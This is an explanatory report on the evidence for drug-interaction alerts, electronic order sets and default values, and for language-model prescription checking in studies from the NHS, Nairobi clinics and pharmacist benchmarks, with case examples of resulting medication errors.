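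The death rates were 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without. The odds ratio is almost 2, but it is based on very few deaths. If the two groups were equal in size and every study counted deaths, about 30 patients died with alerts and 15 without. The interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. Holbrook and colleagues describe the rates as similar, which is fair, but the trials did not prove alerts safe, because the interval also extends to a fourfold increase in the odds of death.

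The other end of the interval is a 12% reduction in those odds, so the data give little support for a large fall in mortality. But total deaths are an insensitive measure of an alert's value, because most patients who die would have died whatever the software displayed, and a bleed that an alert prevents might have put the patient in hospital without being fatal.

One study found that patients in the alert group went home three hours earlier. Holbrook and colleagues call this difference minor and possibly irrelevant.

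Few researchers count serious harm. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* reviewed studies in primary and long-term care, including some of alerts other than interaction alerts. Fourteen studies measured the rate of errors per patient, but only two counted hospital admissions and two counted deaths.

### More favourable reviews and studies

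Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Of the 69 studies they reviewed, 58 (84%) reported that alerts improved prescribing.

Much of the difference comes from which alerts and studies they included. Their review covers warnings about doses, allergies, laboratory results and preferred drugs as well as interactions. All four studies that isolated the effect of allergy alerts found better prescribing, as did six of seven on dose-range alerts but only five of ten on interaction alerts.

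The review also includes 56 studies without randomization, which is a weaker design. Of these, 50 found better prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomized trials. Most of the 56 compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. Without that adjustment, a fall in antibiotic prescribing that happens every summer could be mistaken for the effect of an alert introduced in spring.

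Bell and colleagues' 84% is the share of published studies that reported a benefit, not the share of prescriptions that alerts improve. They did not combine the sizes of the effects, and they warn that journals may be more likely to publish positive results.

Seven of the 10 or 11 studies that measured benefits to patients (the review gives both totals) reported some, including fewer falls and less kidney damage. But the review classifies only two of the seven as tests of interaction alerts, and one of those combined them with other types of alert. In the other, a randomized trial, Bakker and colleagues tailored the alerts to intensive care. Doctors there prescribed fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care. This is the review's best evidence that interaction alerts can help patients, but it comes from one kind of ward and from alerts designed for that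 ward.

Bell and colleagues conclude that improvements in prescribing appear to benefit patients. But they caution in the same article that nobody can assume this, because 84% of the studies did not report patient outcomes. The caution seems better founded than the conclusion, at least for interaction alerts.

*Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (Marshall, 2026) describes a British study which found that integrated digital tools can reduce errors in primary care, and that the most successful set-ups combined several components.

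In September 2026, researchers at Nanyang Business School in Singapore published a much larger study, of about 1,700 doctors and 2.8 million prescriptions. *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई*, an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, reports that errors fell by 8.6% when an AI system warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations as they prescribed. A second article there, *डिजिटल साथी*, describes the 8.6% as the share of potential combination errors that doctors identified and corrected. Neither article explains how the researchers defined an error or which doctors they used for comparison, and neither mentions any effect on patients' health.

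Both articles report that busy doctors benefited most. They also report that doctors learned from the system, which is roughly the opposite of alert fatigue. At first doctors corrected a prescription after a warning, but later they took more care before any warning appeared.

If doctors do learn in this way, override rates can rise while prescribing stays just as safe. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, changes 20 orders and overrides the other 80 alerts. A year later, she has learned to avoid 15 of those 20 orders, so she sees 85 alerts, changes 5 orders and still overrides 80 alerts. Her override rate has risen from 80% to 94%, but her patients receive no more dangerous combinations than before.

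### From a better prescription to better health

A changed order improves a patient's health only if the original would have caused harm that nobody else would have prevented. Some patients take a risky combination without ill effects. In other cases, a pharmacist would have caught the problem, or the prescriber would have noticed an abnormal blood test in time. The groups without alerts in Holbrook's review may also have had these safeguards, leaving less harm for the alerts to prevent.

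Changing an order can also create a new problem. In a randomized trial by Strom and colleagues, a nearly hard-stop alert reduced orders for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole but delayed treatment for four patients who needed the antibiotic immediately. A Greek hospital used an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Prescribing improved and surgical wound infections increased, though the researchers considered the infection rate acceptable.

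Even when alerts work as intended, they may prevent too little harm for a trial to detect. Suppose doctors are about to prescribe a dangerous pair of drugs to 10,000 patients, and the pair harms 1% of patients who take it. Without alerts, doctors change 10% of the orders, so 9,000 patients take the pair and 90 are harmed. With alerts, they change 19%, in line with Holbrook's estimate, so 8,100 take it and 81 are harmed.

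Nine fewer injuries would be a real benefit, and across a country the total could be large. But a trial would need more than 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and even more if it randomized whole wards or practices. Holbrook's eight studies had 43,413 patients in total.

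## How do order sets and default values put errors into treatment plans?

Unlike interaction alerts, order sets and default values can put an error into a plan before the doctor has chosen anything.

Order sets also prevent many errors. *The Hazards of Distraction* (Easty, 2017) cites a study of chemotherapy orders by Meisenberg and colleagues, in which 30.6% of handwritten orders needed significant clarification, compared with 12.6% of orders on preprinted paper forms and 2.2% of orders from electronic order sets. The rate of errors capable of causing harm fell from 4.2% with handwritten orders to 1.5% with preprinted forms and 0.1% with electronic order sets.

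*The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) describes a teaching hospital whose emergency department introduced an order set for septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Afterward, more patients received enough fluid and a suitable antibiotic, and fewer died within 28 days.

The wider evidence is favourable but weak. *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* cites a review of 36 studies of order sets in two widely used EHRs. Thirty reported good results, but few had a high-quality design. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* describes five studies of intensive care units that switched to on-screen ordering. Three found fewer medication errors afterwards, but two found more, probably because of the predefined options.

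### How a ticked box changes prescribing

Changing the order screen can change what doctors order, even when their patients and knowledge stay the same. *The Impact of Changes* summarizes several examples. Olson and colleagues changed the blood tests that follow a transfusion from optional to preselected, and the share of transfusions followed by these tests rose fivefold. When one of the tests, the platelet count, became optional again, the rate fell to a similar degree. Leis and colleagues removed the box for a thyroid test from a critical care admission order set, and inappropriate orders for the test fell from 60.6% to 20%. Jacobs and colleagues preselected three items in a children's asthma order set, and orders for one of them, a breathing test, rose by 40%.

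Other changes have less predictable effects. The 2020 study itself compared two groups of 100 intensive care patients, one admitted before the unit revised its admission order set and one admitted afterwards. The old set offered only proton pump inhibitors to prevent stomach ulcers, and the new one added an H2 blocker, another drug that reduces stomach acid. Use of H2 blockers rose from 0% to 20%, and use of proton pump inhibitors fell from 45% to 25%.

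The hospital also moved lactated Ringer's solution to the top of the list of intravenous fluids to encourage doctors to choose it over normal saline. Orders for lactated Ringer's fell from 17% to 4%. The later patients may have needed less fluid, and many patients arrived from the emergency department with saline already running. A third change, which added regular doses of acetaminophen (paracetamol) alongside the as-needed option, had no effect. A revised order set may not work as planned, so a committee has to check what doctors order from it.

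### Ticking a box out of habit

An order set can include an order that suits nearly every patient but is dangerous for a few. Easty comments on a case published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A 55-year-old woman with metastatic cancer came to hospital with a subdural haematoma, a collection of blood between the skull and the brain. She was alert, and a neurosurgeon advised only a repeat scan a week later, so the hospital admitted her for observation. The admission order set included low-molecular-weight heparin, which prevents clots in hospital patients but can worsen bleeding.

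She went home after about 36 hours. A scan already planned for her cancer that day showed that the haematoma had grown and the shift of the brain from its midline had increased from 5 mm to 11 mm. She returned to hospital, and her mental state deteriorated the next day. Surgeons removed the blood, but she developed pneumonia and sepsis and died ten days after admission.

No one noticed the heparin until a committee reviewed the patient's death. The admitting doctor hadn't realized she had ordered it, and said she had just been "clicking boxes" while distracted by another complex patient. Nearly all the patients she admitted qualified for clot prevention, so ticking that box was almost always right. The committee judged the order an error that may have contributed to the death.

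A drug–drug interaction check would not have caught this mistake, because the heparin conflicted with a diagnosis, not another drug. A general reminder might not have helped either. In a simulation, Easty and his colleagues placed a caution at the end of medication orders telling staff to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but it did not increase the number of errors staff found.

A paediatric hospitalist quoted in Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* objects to order sets that open with drugs already ticked. Leaving the boxes unticked would remove one cause of error, but it might not stop clinicians from ordering unsuitable drugs. Easty argues that clinicians rarely question the items in a set even when they have to select them one by one, and he would separate the essential items from those that may be unsafe for some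 patients.

### Doses and times that nobody changed

A default can also be wrong in a single field. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analysed 324 reports of events involving default values in EHRs. Of these, 200 involved a wrong time, 71 a wrong dose and 28 an inappropriate automatic stop. Of the 168 reports that gave a source for the error, 128 attributed it to a default that nobody had changed.

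Default times help nurses coordinate their rounds, but the standard time may not suit a new order. If a hospital gives once-daily drugs at 9 a.m. and a doctor orders an antibiotic at 10 a.m., the software may schedule the first dose for the next morning, 23 hours later. A default can also make a dose too early. In one Pennsylvania report, a clinician accepted a default time for morphine that came too soon after the previous dose, and the extra dose temporarily harmed the patient.

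The agency described three other cases of temporary harm. One patient received a default dose of muscle relaxant higher than the prescriber intended. Another developed a fever after a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic. In the third case, a default note attached to an antidiuretic drug read "per respiratory therapy". The nurses thought respiratory therapists were giving the drug, so nobody gave it, and the patient's sodium kept rising.

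A prescriber who enters the right value can still end up with the wrong order. In 19 reports, the software overwrote something the user had entered. For example, a doctor might type 8 p.m. for the first dose and then change the frequency, causing the software to reset the time to 9 a.m. In another 16 reports, the software filled in a field the user had left blank. The doctor may not look at the field again, and a nurse who reads the finished order can't tell whether the doctor or the software chose the value unless the screen shows which.

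These figures can't show how often defaults cause errors, because nobody counted the orders on which they worked well. I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors* says that analysts searched 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, found 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed that 324 were relevant. The search may have missed reports from nurses who did not know that a wrong dose came from a default, since they would have had no reason to use the word. Of the 324 events, 314 caused no harm and six were unsafe conditions that had not yet led to a harmful event.

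Even a harmless error takes time to correct. Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018) held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at two English hospitals for *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*. Pharmacists could make small corrections themselves on a paper chart, but in the electronic system they had to ask a doctor to make them. One doctor estimated that 30% to 40% of pharmacists' messages concerned doses that differed from the system's standard one.

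The participants saw defaults as a particular problem on admission wards, where the doctor needs to record what the patient already takes. If a patient takes 80 mg of a statin at home and the default is 40 mg, accepting the default halves the dose. A pharmacist also described doctors who left the wrong inhaler selected for an asthma drug because it came first in the alphabetical list.

Doctors who later see an unusual prescription may not know whether it was a mistake. One doctor in the study wondered whether a colleague had changed a dose deliberately, found no explanation in the notes and corrected it, assuming it was an error. Another preferred to leave such doses alone when covering a ward out of hours. Either choice can be wrong if the record does not show which doses the prescriber intended.

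### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a wrong unit of measurement led to a 39-fold overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The patient, Pablo Garcia, was a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease who had come in for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, that evening. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, investigated the case, which inspired his book *The Digital Doctor*.

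The doctor meant to order 160 mg, measured by the trimethoprim in the tablet. The order went through as 160 mg for each kilogram of body weight. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, so the number of tablets equalled the boy's weight in kilograms:

| | Intended order | Actual order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dose entered | 160 mg | 160 mg per kg |
| Multiplied by weight | no | about 38.5 kg |
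| Total trimethoprim | 160 mg | about 6,160 mg |
| Double-strength tablets | 1 | about 38.5 |

At the usual adult dosage of two tablets a day, this single dose was about 19 days' supply. The number 160 was correct, so the order may have looked right to anyone who did not also read the unit.

Several safeguards after the doctor's signature did not prevent the overdose. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that the physicians, pharmacists and nurses involved all carried out the order as the EHR displayed it. The World's *When technology goes wrong* (2016) lists the hospital's pop-up alerts and automated handling of prescriptions among the contributing factors.

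The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was the last professional who could have stopped the dose. She had worked at the hospital for ten months, and the dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets (The World's account rounds the figure). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

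The scan compared the tablet with the order, as it was designed to. It could detect the wrong drug or patient but not an error in the order itself, and the confirmation gave Levitt a reason to distrust her own doubts. Hours later, Garcia had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Wachter does not think the computer malfunctioned in the usual sense. On his blog Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr quotes him as saying that many of the new safety gaps did not come from the computer doing something wrong. Carr adds that the software was built on assumptions that differed from the staff's.

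### Missing, duplicate and copied orders

A treatment plan can be dangerous because it omits an order. In *Unexpected Drawbacks of Electronic Order Sets*, McGreevey (2016) discusses another AHRQ case, of a 70-year-old man with advanced prostate cancer and severe muscle weakness. His potassium was very low, at 2.2 mmol/L, and his magnesium was also low. Patients who lack both often need both replaced. The resident chose the order set that matched the potassium result and signed it. While receiving potassium through a drip, the man developed ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Staff did not attempt resuscitation because he had a do-not-resuscitate order, and he died.

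The hospital had recently moved from paper to electronic ordering. Its old paper form listed potassium and magnesium together, so a doctor who ordered one saw the other. The conversion team made a separate electronic order set for each to keep each screen simple. The team did not realize that the old layout had worked as a reminder. An internal investigation concluded that the change contributed to the fatal treatment error.

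McGreevey suggests that the doctors may have expected the new system to prompt them about magnesium, as the paper form had. One remedy is a corollary order, a suggestion that appears when a doctor places a related order. For example, an order for potassium could bring up one for magnesium. But some patients need only potassium, and the suggestion could lead doctors to give them magnesium unnecessarily. McGreevey's hospital doesn't link the two orders, although it does link warfarin to the blood tests that monitor it.

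Overlapping order sets can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a set for urinary infection includes 1 g of acetaminophen every six hours for fever, and a set for pain includes the same drug at the same dose. A doctor who signs both has ordered 8 g a day, twice the usual adult maximum. Each set is safe alone, so a committee that reviews them separately will find nothing wrong. The hospital needs a check that adds up the doses of each drug across all of the patient's orders.

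Copied text can lead a clinician to restart a drug that another clinician has stopped. *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records*, a review of research, reports that clinicians copy and paste from earlier notes to complete new ones, at the risk of repetition and error. For example, a cardiologist might replace the warfarin of the woman with the urinary infection with apixaban, another drug that slows clotting. The coded medication list is now correct, but the instruction to continue warfarin remains in a copied paragraph. If the admitting doctor follows it, the woman could receive both drugs and bleed. Each copy also puts a new date on the old instruction, which makes it look current.

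### Errors in chemotherapy templates

Cancer treatment often follows a protocol that fixes the drugs, doses and days of each cycle. Stored templates can prevent errors, as Meisenberg's results suggest, but a mistake in a template repeats with every use. In *Guidelines on preventing errors in chemotherapy now being revised*, the pharmacist DeChristoforo gives the example of a template that contains 3.2 mg/kg instead of 3.5 mg/kg. A 70 kg patient would receive 224 mg instead of 245 mg, about 9% too little. Few nurses would find that dose odd. If 30 patients each had six cycles with one dose per cycle, the template would produce 180 wrong doses.

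A typing error in South Australia led to a much larger underdose. The health minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2016) that ten patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, five at each of two hospitals, received cytarabine once a day instead of twice. According to the limbic, an Australian medical news site, staff made the error while writing new treatment protocols in mid-2014, and the wrong version went onto an intranet before anyone corrected it.

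A pharmacist found the mistake, and a senior doctor had the protocol amended. But the group email that alerted clinicians "did little to highlight the error", according to an official report quoted by the limbic. Patients received the wrong schedule over six months. The deputy coroner later investigated the deaths of four of the ten patients. The inquiry also found a similar typing error in another protocol, according to InDaily's *Inquiry finds multiple failures in SA chemo bungle* (2015).

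The review panel blamed serious failures in clinical governance, including not telling patients that the protocol was non-standard. The typing error started the problem, but weak checks and a poor correction let it continue. Someone who corrects a template also has to find any old copies and every patient whose treatment already follows them.

Electronic plans create some errors of their own. According to PSNet, a doctor may accidentally sign for extra drugs or cycles, or change one part of a plan without the change carrying through properly to the rest. For example, a doctor might reduce a dose in the second cycle because of side effects, but the third cycle might return to the full dose.

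A correct template is also dangerous when it is used for the wrong patient. In a case described by PSNet, a man with metastatic penile cancer needed a three-day regimen, but his orders came from a higher-dose, five-day set for germ cell cancer. An oncology fellow found the mistake when she rechecked the orders after speaking with him. He went home later that day with no ill effects.

### Keeping order sets current

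An order set that was right when a committee approved it can become wrong as medical knowledge changes. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports concerned defaults that no longer matched practice. PSNet's *From guideline to order set to patient harm* (2018) summarizes an editorial by Shah and Cifu, who warn about order sets based on outdated or equivocal evidence. A guideline may call a treatment reasonable for some patients and explain the doubts, but when a hospital turns that advice into a ticked box in an order set, the doctor doesn't see the explanation.

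Outdated content in a popular order set quickly reaches many treatment plans. At the five Australian hospitals in *Patterns and Perceptions*, staff used an order set for acute pain 325,664 times during three five-month periods from 2019 to 2021, or more than 700 times a day. A wrong dose in that set could enter about 5,000 plans in a week. Keeping sets up to date takes repeated work by clinical and non-clinical staff. McGreevey notes that a small proportion of sets accounts for most use, so hospitals could review those first and retire some of the rest. He also warns that sets doctors make for their own use can lead to undesirable variations in care.

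Clinicians also need to be able to use a set at the moment they make the decision. *Things I wish I knew when implementing an ambulatory antimicrobial stewardship program* describes a US health system that offered antibiotic orders with the dose and duration already filled in. In the emergency department, the share of optimal prescriptions rose from 8% to only 23% after the hospital trained its staff and introduced the orders. In primary care, the same approach made no statistically significant difference. The article attributes such disappointing results to tools that were too passive or did not fit how clinicians worked.

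## How reliable are language models at checking prescriptions?

A language model can process most of a patient's record at once, including free text, whereas a fixed rule compares only the few coded items its author chose. The model could therefore, in principle, find warfarin mentioned only in a clinic letter. In tests so far, models have been much better at detecting that something is wrong with a patient's medicines than at working out what to do about it.

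### From the record to a list of problems

Software first turns the patient's record into text and sends it to the model with written instructions, called a prompt. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), the text listed each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays in date order. The prompt asked the model to review the patient's medicines as an expert clinician would, covering interactions, doses, missing tests and missing protective drugs. The model returned a list of problems with evidence from the record, a proposed action, and an estimated probability that the patient needed one.

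Some systems add a retrieval step, in which software searches a drug reference or a set of guidelines for passages relevant to the patient and puts them in the prompt. The model can then take a dose limit from a passage instead of reproducing one from its training. The system in the NHS study had no such step.

Language models and rule-based checks tend to err differently. A pharmacist can fill a gap in a rule's database, but a model has no such entry to correct, and its answer can change between runs. Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times on the same records and used a second language model to score each answer from 0 to 1 against a clinician's findings. The scores of a patient's best and worst runs differed by 0.55 on average, and answers were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

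A language model can also generate false information about a drug's ingredients, which a rule-based alert can't do. Because the model's output includes a proposed action as well as a warning, it can correctly identify a danger but recommend the wrong remedy.

### The Cheshire and Merseyside study

The NHS study used the coded records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. From a test set of 200,000, the researchers chose 300 patients in three groups of 100. Patients in the first group had each triggered at least one of ten fixed safety rules, such as a rule for warfarin with an antibiotic. Those in the second had triggered none but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their general practice. For the third group, the researchers picked 50 patients whom the model had flagged and 50 whom it had not, all from the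 other patients who had triggered no rule. They later excluded 23 patients because of data problems, leaving 277.

The main model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run. One clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed every patient, with the record and the model's answer on screen.

| Clinician's finding and model's answer | Patients |
|---|---:|
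| **Clinician found a problem** | **206** |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 |
| Model also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 |
| **Clinician found no problem** | **71** |
| Model flagged nothing | 59 |

The model flagged every patient who had a problem (100% sensitivity) and left 59 of the 71 patients without one unflagged (83.1% specificity). By those two measures, it looks better than most interaction alerts. But its whole answer was right for only 130 patients, or 46.9%. These were the 59 it correctly left unflagged and 71 patients who had a problem, about a third of that group.

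Most of the partly wrong lists mixed real problems with false ones. For 28 patients, everything on the list was correct, but the clinician found another problem that the model had missed. Nothing on the list would have prompted a doctor to look for it.

Even these results are probably too favourable, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case. Normand and colleagues estimated the effect from the repeated runs. When the model had flagged a patient, it did so again 96.4% of the time. When it had not flagged a patient, it gave the same result only 62.9% of the time. At those rates, a new run would have matched the clinician's judgement of whether a patient had a problem in roughly 88% of cases, but the run the clinician saw matched it in 95.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that seeing the answer influenced the clinician. The perfect sensitivity deserves particular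 caution, because it means the clinician never found a problem in a patient the model had not flagged.

The researchers had deliberately included many complicated patients, so they used the third group to estimate how the model would perform in the general population. They expected it to flag 46.3% of adults and to be right about 90.2% of those, with a specificity of 92.3%. That positive predictive value is far above the 8.3% in the earlier example of 1,000 orders, mainly because this check looked for any significant problem in a whole record. The researchers estimated that 41.5% of adults had one. These estimates are based on only 95 patients and the same clinician. They also cover only whether a problem exists, so a practice that reviewed the flagged patients, nearly half of its adults, would still have to decide what to do about each.

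The model did worse for patients on many medicines, who have the most to gain from a review. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on the clinician's assessments, its answers averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

### Where the model went wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types. The most common, with 51 failures, was overconfidence when the record left something uncertain. In one case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had recently been given verapamil. The drug is unsafe in her kind of heart disease, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. But she was taking it to control her heart rate. The clinician wanted someone to confirm this was the reason first, then consider a safer drug and speak to a specialist.

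In 49 failures, the model followed a standard guideline that did not suit the patient. In one case, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, but the clinician thought stopping them had been reasonable end-of-life planning.

Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British healthcare works. In one case, a 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model treated the smaller tablet as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping it, but her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The prompt included an explanation that doctors often combine tablets this way.

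Only 25 failures were errors of fact. For example, Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina, but across three patients the model described it as containing the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid.

In the remaining 23, the model had a sensible goal but an unsafe way of reaching it, which the study calls process blindness. For example, a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity was taking a contraceptive pill that may work less well at her weight. The model recommended stopping the pill and then discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

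Failures of context and judgement outnumbered factual errors by 153 to 25. Normand and colleagues conclude that giving models more drug information would not fix most of the failures. But this ratio depends on how they classified the failures, and a good drug reference might have prevented some that they did not count as factual errors. For example, they classified a failure to suggest folic acid for a patient on methotrexate as overconfidence, and a recommendation for a nonexistent 6 mg perindopril tablet as a misunderstanding of practice.

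An experienced clinician also rated the harm that each failure would probably cause if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5%, and moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or permanent injury, from 7.5%. Only the verapamil recommendation could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death. These were reviews of long-term medicines, where there is often time to notice a mistake, so the same kinds of failure could do more damage in an emergency department.

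The study also shows how fixed rules performed on some of the same patients. After the researchers dropped two faulty rules, 73 patients flagged by a rule remained. The clinician disagreed with the rule in 22 of them (30.1%), including three of the ten flagged for warfarin with an antibiotic. The clinician confirmed the rule's finding in 52 patients (the paper also gives the number as 51). The model flagged all 52, but in nine it did not name the problem the rule had found, so a practice that replaced its rules with this model would have lost those nine warnings.

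Some features of the test made the model's task harder than necessary. The records held coded data without the doctors' notes, so the reason for an unusual prescription was often missing. The model had no drug reference and could not ask for more information. The prompt also required decisive actions, so "stop diltiazem" was acceptable but a suggestion to review the patient's heart drugs was not. This requirement may have contributed to the model's overconfidence.

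Performance also depended on the model. On the automated score, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459 and a smaller version averaged 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.196 and a version with extra medical training scored 0.239, so medical training helped much less than using a stronger general model. The researchers could not run the largest models available in 2025 inside the secure system that held the records.

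### Exam questions

Tests with invented patients are cheaper to run, but their results conflict on how good the models are. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 2,443 simulated consultations, each followed by a choice of three drugs. One drug was unrelated to the patient's symptoms, another treated them but was unsafe because of the patient's condition or other medicines, and the third was effective and safe.

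The best model, DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly in 59.27% of the cases that involved a patient's condition and 38.12% of those that involved a drug interaction. The eight models averaged 28.18% on the interaction cases, below the 33% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the unsafe drug also treats the symptoms, so a model that matches drugs to symptoms but misses the interaction will always choose it.

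The answer key may also contain errors. The researchers treated a drug as safe if their database did not list the relevant risk for it, then used GPT-4 to score the cases and select the best. GPT-4 answered only 30.36% of the interaction questions correctly, so its scores are weak evidence that the drugs labelled "safe" were safe.

Models did far better in *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with 27 clinical pharmacists from three hospitals on 100 questions from pharmacists' training textbooks. On questions with one right answer, pharmacists averaged 83.3% to 90.2%, depending on rank, and the best model, Grok-4, scored 94.1%. On ten questions with several right answers, pharmacists found the complete set 20% to 23% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model.

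The 39 short-answer questions, which required identifying what was wrong with a prescription, came closest to a pharmacist's daily work. All average scores were low. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.431 out of 1, and the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.322. GPT-4o averaged 0.230, slightly below the most junior pharmacists.

The pharmacists took the test without the reference books they would have at work. Textbook cases also include the relevant facts and few others. In the Cheshire and Merseyside records, the typical patient had 666 entries from general practice, and a reviewer had to decide which were relevant. A model can therefore score higher than pharmacists on a test and still make errors with real records, such as recommending that a dying woman restart four drugs.

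A model that outscores a pharmacist on an exam also won't necessarily help one at work. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ong and colleagues (2024), who used 23 complex cases containing 61 prescribing errors to test a model that retrieved drug information. When a pharmacist worked with the model, in its "copilot" mode, accuracy was 54.1%, which leaves plenty of room for errors to get through. The cases were written for the test, so the result can't show whether, in a real pharmacy, the pairing would catch more errors than a pharmacist without the model.

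Every model in the NHS study and the two exams dates from August 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of models released in 2026, which may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers clinicians' questions, and its maker claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin examined its advice about medicines, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). They found that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that did not apply. The second mistake matters for any system that relies on retrieval, because a genuine study can support wrong advice if it concerns a different kind of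 patient. These examples do not establish an error rate, but they are reason enough to check a dose elsewhere, as Bergsbaken recommends.

### The clinics in Nairobi

The strongest evidence that a model can help comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinics' checking tool, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

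Whenever a clinical officer completes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model. The prompt includes a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow displays a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

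Penda had to solve several practical problems first. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The team then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. During testing, acknowledging a red alert could set off another check and another red alert, until the engineers changed what triggered the check.

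Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to clinicians, some of whom had the tool and some of whom did not. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The study was written by staff of Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

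Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a more rigorous trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

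The trial also found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, although the interval was wide. The odds that expert reviewers rated a treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, emphasises this improvement. But the reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down, so a tool that prompts clinicians to complete their notes may improve the ratings more than the treatment.

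Fourteen days is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Early treatment could greatly help that child without changing the rate of treatment failure in the first fourteen days.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 of the model's red alerts. The experts judged 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in 28.4%. The trial may have found so little effect on patients partly because clinicians often did not fully follow good advice.

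### Models that decide which alerts to hide

Machine learning can also reduce the number of alerts doctors see by filtering those that ordinary rules produce. Developers train a statistical model on past alerts, with details such as the drug pair, the dose, the patient's age and test results, and what the doctor did. For each new alert, the model estimates the probability that the doctor will override it, and the software hides the alert if that probability exceeds a limit set by the hospital. For instance, if doctors almost always dismiss potassium warnings for patients with healthy kidneys, the filter could hide those warnings without anyone having to write a rule for it.

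Treating every override as proof that an alert was useless can lead a filter to hide alerts that doctors should have followed. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past alerts for one drug pair. Doctors changed the order after 50 of them and overrode the other 950, but a pharmacist review finds that 150 of the overrides were wrong. The alert was worth showing 200 times. A filter trained only on the doctors' responses counts the 150 mistakes as evidence against the alert. If no other details separate the useful alerts from the rest, the filter estimates a 95% chance of an override and hides every alert for that pair.

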